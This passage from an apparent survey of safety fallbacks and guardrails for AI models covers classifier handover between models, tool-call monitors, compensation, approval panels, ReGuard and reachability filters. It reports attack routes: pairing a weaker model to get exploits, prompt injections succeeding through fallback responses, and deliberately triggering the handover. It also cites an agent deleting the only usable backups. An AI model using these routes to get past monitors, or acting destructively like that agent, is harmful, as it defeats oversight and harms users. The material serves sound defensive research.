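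The gap between two models also depends on the task. In the system card's test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level of exploit on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. But when the task was to find a vulnerability, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent. Handing requests from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5 would therefore reduce an attacker's ability to write exploits but not to find vulnerabilities.

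### Combining models

An attacker can use the strong model and the weak one together. paddo describes a test in which a team from Trajectory Labs worked for 74 hours and sent 6,500 requests, but never got Fable 5.1 to produce a working exploit by itself. The team did obtain four exploits with the help of a second, weaker model. The argument from lower capability compares Fable's flagged answers with those of Opus 4.8, so it does not account for what an attacker can do with both.

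A mid-stream handover creates such a combination by itself, since Opus 4.8 continues from Fable's text. In a long programming task, Fable may have done most of the difficult work before the classifier fires. The claim that the user gets only Opus 4.8's performance is most convincing when the classifier stops the request before Fable has written anything.

### Where the fallback is less safe

The same company trains Fable and Opus with similar methods and goals, so a flaw in that training could affect both models, a common-cause failure. For misuse, this matters less than it would in an aircraft, because the argument already allows for a fallback that complies with harmful requests. It matters more for failures that do not require great skill, such as deceiving the user.

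The weaker model is also less safe in some respects. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for a user. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against such attacks with the fallback switched on, and paddo collects the results. In one coding test, the system handed 64 percent of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through that model's responses, and none through the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1. In a computer-use test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through fallback responses.

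These numbers overstate the difference between the models because the classifiers sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback and the rest to Fable. But if the fallback follows a hidden instruction, its weakness at writing exploits does not protect the user. An attacker might even trigger the handover by putting suspicious text in a web page, and then face the model that is easier to mislead.

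The system card's assessment of general behavior found a similar effect. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks rated as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

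## Does the pattern work better when the model acts through tools or machines?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, change a database or steer a robot. A tool call has a fixed form. For example, a call to make a payment specifies an amount and an account number. Software can hold the call until a monitor has checked it, and can test many of its effects directly, such as whether a payment would overdraw the account. With prose, the monitor has to predict what a reader will do with the text.

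*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks tool calls against formally verified policies. In its tests, 1,702 calls never reached a tool, 1,613 because they broke a policy, 17 because they had malformed arguments, and 72 because of faults in the connecting software. An agent can often recover from such a refusal by proposing something else. In the simulated sales negotiations of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), 42 of 50 included a recovery and ended in a valid agreement. But as with text, every retry gives an imperfect monitor another chance to approve something harmful.

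The bigger difficulty is that a refusal can come in the middle of a task. Waymo's taxis blocked streets while they waited for help, and an agent that stops halfway can also leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

### Where the recovery region of a payment ends

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $5,000. The money may go only to the supplier, and the company's books must match what it has really paid. The agent takes four steps:

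| Step | If the agent stops here | Can the system undo the steps so far? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve $5,000 in the company's account | No rule is broken | Yes, by releasing the money |
| 2. Mark the invoice as paid | The books are wrong | Yes, by marking it unpaid and releasing the money |
| 3. Send the money | The books are right again, if the account was the supplier's | Not reliably, because the recipient may keep it |
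| 4. Email a confirmation | The task is complete | No, the system can only send a correction |

Suppose the account number came from a forged invoice. A monitor that detects this after step 2 can still prevent the loss, but a fallback that only stops would leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid. A fallback that undoes steps 1 and 2 would satisfy both rules. Its recovery region ends when the money leaves at step 3, because no fallback can guarantee its return from a thief.

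Better design makes more stopping points safe. If the agent marks the invoice as "payment pending" instead of "paid", it can also stop safely after step 2. The agent can also do every reversible step and every check before it sends anything. *Cordon* (2026) describes software for agents that can roll back local changes made inside a transaction but has to delay, audit or compensate for effects on the outside world.

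Staging delays the irreversible step. The agent might schedule the transfer for two hours later, so that anyone can cancel it before then. Like a buffer for text, the delay is too short if checking takes longer than the delay lasts. An employee might need three hours, for example, to reach the supplier and confirm the account number.

A compensating action makes up for an earlier step without erasing it, as a refund does for a charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database technique in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. In the example, if the bank rejects the transfer, the system first marks the invoice unpaid and then releases the reserved money.

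Compensation has limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email and that compensation is hard when several agents work at once. Another agent might see the invoice marked as paid and close the supplier's file before the first agent corrects the entry. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the compensating actions, because the model can make them up. An improvised fallback is not a trusted one, so developers should write and test compensating actions in advance.

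Restarting an agent is also risky because the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Approval gates for infrastructure and industrial advice

A program can check whether an account is on an approved list, but checking other actions requires judgment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a database server. It finds a folder called "active" among the backups, takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The command was correctly written and the agent had permission to run it, so a check of those two things would have let it through. Moving the files to a holding area would have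 kept the step reversible, but it would not have freed any space if the holding area was on the same disk.

In He and Yu's design, the agent has no power to make changes itself. A change goes through four stages:

1. The agent submits the proposed change with the evidence for it.
2. Software scores the possible harm. The score depends on the worst of three things: how much the change affects and with what privileges, how irreversible it is, and how sensitive the data are. Missing evidence raises the score.
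3. Two, four or seven language models review the proposal, with more reviewers for riskier changes. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Reviewers in critical roles have a veto.
4. A separate gate checks the signed votes and makes the change only if they meet the threshold.

He and Yu compared this panel with simpler checks:

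| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These results come from scenarios that the researchers generated from templates, not from changes at a working company. The advantage also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. When their failures were fully correlated in a simulation, the mixed panel approved 8.4 percent of unsafe changes.

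He and Yu guarantee that no change can happen without the required votes, as long as the gate works and its keys are secure. They explicitly do not claim a mathematical guarantee that an approved change is safe. They did not test financial systems, so their results may not apply to the payment example.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue against letting language models make such decisions, because the judging model may share the proposing model's blind spots. In their company's system for engineering and space operations, learned models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and a validated physics calculation or algorithm determines the final decision. This is closer to Simplex, but it needs a calculation that gives the right answer. Engineers have one for a satellite's path, but nobody has one for whether a company still needs a backup. Fixed rules approved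 over a third of the unsafe changes in He and Yu's test.

Industrial advice also raises the question of what a model should do when it lacks evidence or authority. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) assesses recommendations for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Each recommendation must pass five checks on its form, the evidence, the hazard, the permitted actions and the physical consequences. A good result on one check cannot make up for failing another. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions, and in one case the model must escalate because it has no authority to act.

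ADMITBench tests recommendations offline and is not a switching controller. According to Misra and colleagues, a pass means only that one recommendation met the rules written for one plant. It does not certify the model or the plant, or authorize deployment.

For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises developers to review every sensitive tool call before execution and to pause high-risk changes for human approval. If no reviewer is available, the system should block the call. Blocking is sensible for a bank transfer that has not been sent, but blocking a call halfway through a task can leave the accounts incorrect. The developer therefore also has to decide what happens to the steps already taken.

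### ReGuard: learning when to intervene and how to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action instead of only refusing it. They define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the wording of the model's output. A margin ℓ measures how far a state is from failure. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

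The safety value V of a state is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller does everything it can to prevent failure:

V = max over all ways of acting ( min over all future times ℓ )

The states with V ≥ 0 form the recovery region of the best possible fallback. Karnik and Bansal's value for text instead predicts what happens if nobody intervenes.

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and can remove two more items before checkout, where only the final total counts. The cart contains items for $35, $30, $25 and $10. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $35, so V is 15. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the total falls, but the agent can no longer meet the budget, because removing the $35 item next still leaves $55. V is then −5.

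ReGuard learns a value Q for each action a in a situation z by trial and error in a simulator. Leaving out a discount for the distant future, the rule is

Q(z, a) = min { ℓ(next state), V(next situation) }

and V is the highest Q of any action available. The monitor and the fallback both come from Q. If the agent's action has a positive Q, it goes through. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest Q. The researchers trained a language model with one billion parameters to estimate Q from a text description of the situation.

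They tested it on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can steer left, right or straight ahead, but cannot brake. It has to pass two obstacles and reach the end of the track. In the first test, each system steered the whole way:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
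| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The small trained model did much better than the larger general-purpose ones and came fairly close to the filter with perfect information. GPT-5 is no longer current and had little chance to reason, so the gap might be smaller with today's models.

In the next test, ReGuard took over only when its monitor raised an alarm. It protected three language models of different sizes without retraining and gave each the highest success rate of the guardrails tested. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor that had learned only whether the next action would cause a failure. Many crashes counted as prevented because this monitor stopped the simulation, but a real car at that speed would have kept moving.

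Giving the next-step monitor a good fallback hardly helped. One of the fallbacks reached the goal 81.9 percent of the time when it steered throughout, but the monitor called on it too late. The distances in the test show why. The car moves 5 m between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 m, and an obstacle has a radius of 10 m on the same scale. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start turning at least

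√((12 + 10)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 m

before it reaches the edge. A monitor that looks only 5 m ahead raises no alarm until the car is within 5 m, when no steering can prevent the crash. ReGuard's monitor learned together with its fallback, so it usually intervened while there was still room.

However, ReGuard overestimates how often its fallback can keep the car safe. Its monitor approved 99 percent of the actions from which the fallback could do so, but also 44 percent of those from which it could not. In Simplex terms, the estimated recovery region is too large, which is more dangerous than one that is too small.

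The evidence from shopping is much more limited. The agent started from eight different carts with a $50 budget and could remove up to five items. ReGuard met the budget for seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model that ReGuard is based on met it for five.

Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. When the driver ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, success rose from 26.4 to only 41.6 percent. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this test mainly measured whether it could persuade the driver, which a fallback must do if it acts through a person.

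The researchers offer no formal guarantee. Their method needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of actions, which many agent tasks lack, and its safety rule is fixed during training. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two environments and found that using prediction more did not steadily improve safety and could reduce the number of completed tasks. Agents sometimes broke safety rules even after receiving correct predictions. ReGuard's switch avoids part of this problem because it acts directly on the predicted value instead of letting the agent decide how to use it.

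### Reachability filters with formal guarantees

A filter can come with a proof of safety if the robot is able to stop. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o steer a small wheeled robot in simulation and a model car in a laboratory. GPT-4o proposes the next few movements, and the filter computes a reachable set for each step, which contains every position the robot could be in, given the uncertainty in its motion. The filter computes these sets from recorded movements, so engineers don't need an exact model of the robot.

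If a reachable set touches an obstacle, the filter tries to adjust the plan. If it cannot find a safe version within one time step, the robot follows the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The proof is the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex, and it holds whatever GPT-4o proposes. It requires the following:

- The robot starts in a safe state, can brake to a standstill within a known number of steps, and can stay there indefinitely.
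- The obstacles do not move, and the robot senses all of them at once.
- Disturbances stay within a known limit.
- The recorded data cover the robot's possible movements well enough to limit how far its behavior can differ from them.

The robot had no collisions in the reported tests. Each check took the filter between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The filter let the robot come within 0.1 m of obstacles, whereas one that looked only one step ahead needed a distance of 0.5 m. The guarantee covers collisions but not progress, and some wordings of the prompt kept GPT-4o from planning successfully.

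The sensing assumption is hard to meet outside a laboratory. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that the filter and the planner can fail together if they use the same corrupted camera images or map. Returning control can also be difficult. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that a safety filter can push a robot into situations that were rare in its controller's training, and proposes training the controller on several ways to complete a task.

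*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies reachability to software tools. Engineers describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "account confirmed" and "money sent" for the payment. The method uses logs to estimate how actions change these facts, then limits the probability of irreversible harm over a whole task. Like Wan and colleagues' risk bound, this limit holds for every controller that acts through the filter. The limit depends on the engineers choosing facts that capture the danger and on the logs representing how the tools will behave.

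### Safe plans while a slow model reasons

A payment can be delayed while a language model evaluates it, but a drone keeps moving during the evaluation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the monitor into two parts. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with scenes from earlier normal flights. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it is dangerous and, if so, selects a fallback.

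The drone's planner maintains a route to each of several safe landing areas and requires all of these routes to begin with the same movements. When the detector raises an alarm, the drone flies this shared part, usually slowing down, while the language model reasons. Every landing area that was available at the alarm is therefore still within reach when the model answers.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that kept fallback routes but ignored the delay succeeded 23 percent of the time, and one that started planning only after the danger was confirmed succeeded 15 percent of the time. These figures don't show whether the model chose the right landing area. In a separate test with written scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognized 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and called for a fallback in 10 percent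 of harmless ones.

The guarantee depends on the answer arriving within a fixed time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average when queried from a drone's onboard computer. At about 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would travel 47 m in that time. A practical system needs a longer shared route or a faster model, and a default landing area in case the answer is late.

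The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) still lists this approach among the current remedies for slow models, and adds that developers rarely specify what a robot should do while its model reasons. Even if a robot on the ground takes the obvious option and stops, people around it may keep moving. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) simulated a robot in a building with four pedestrians who never gave way. The robot never hit anyone while it was moving, but in 23 percent of 63,000 missions, a pedestrian walked into it after it had stopped.
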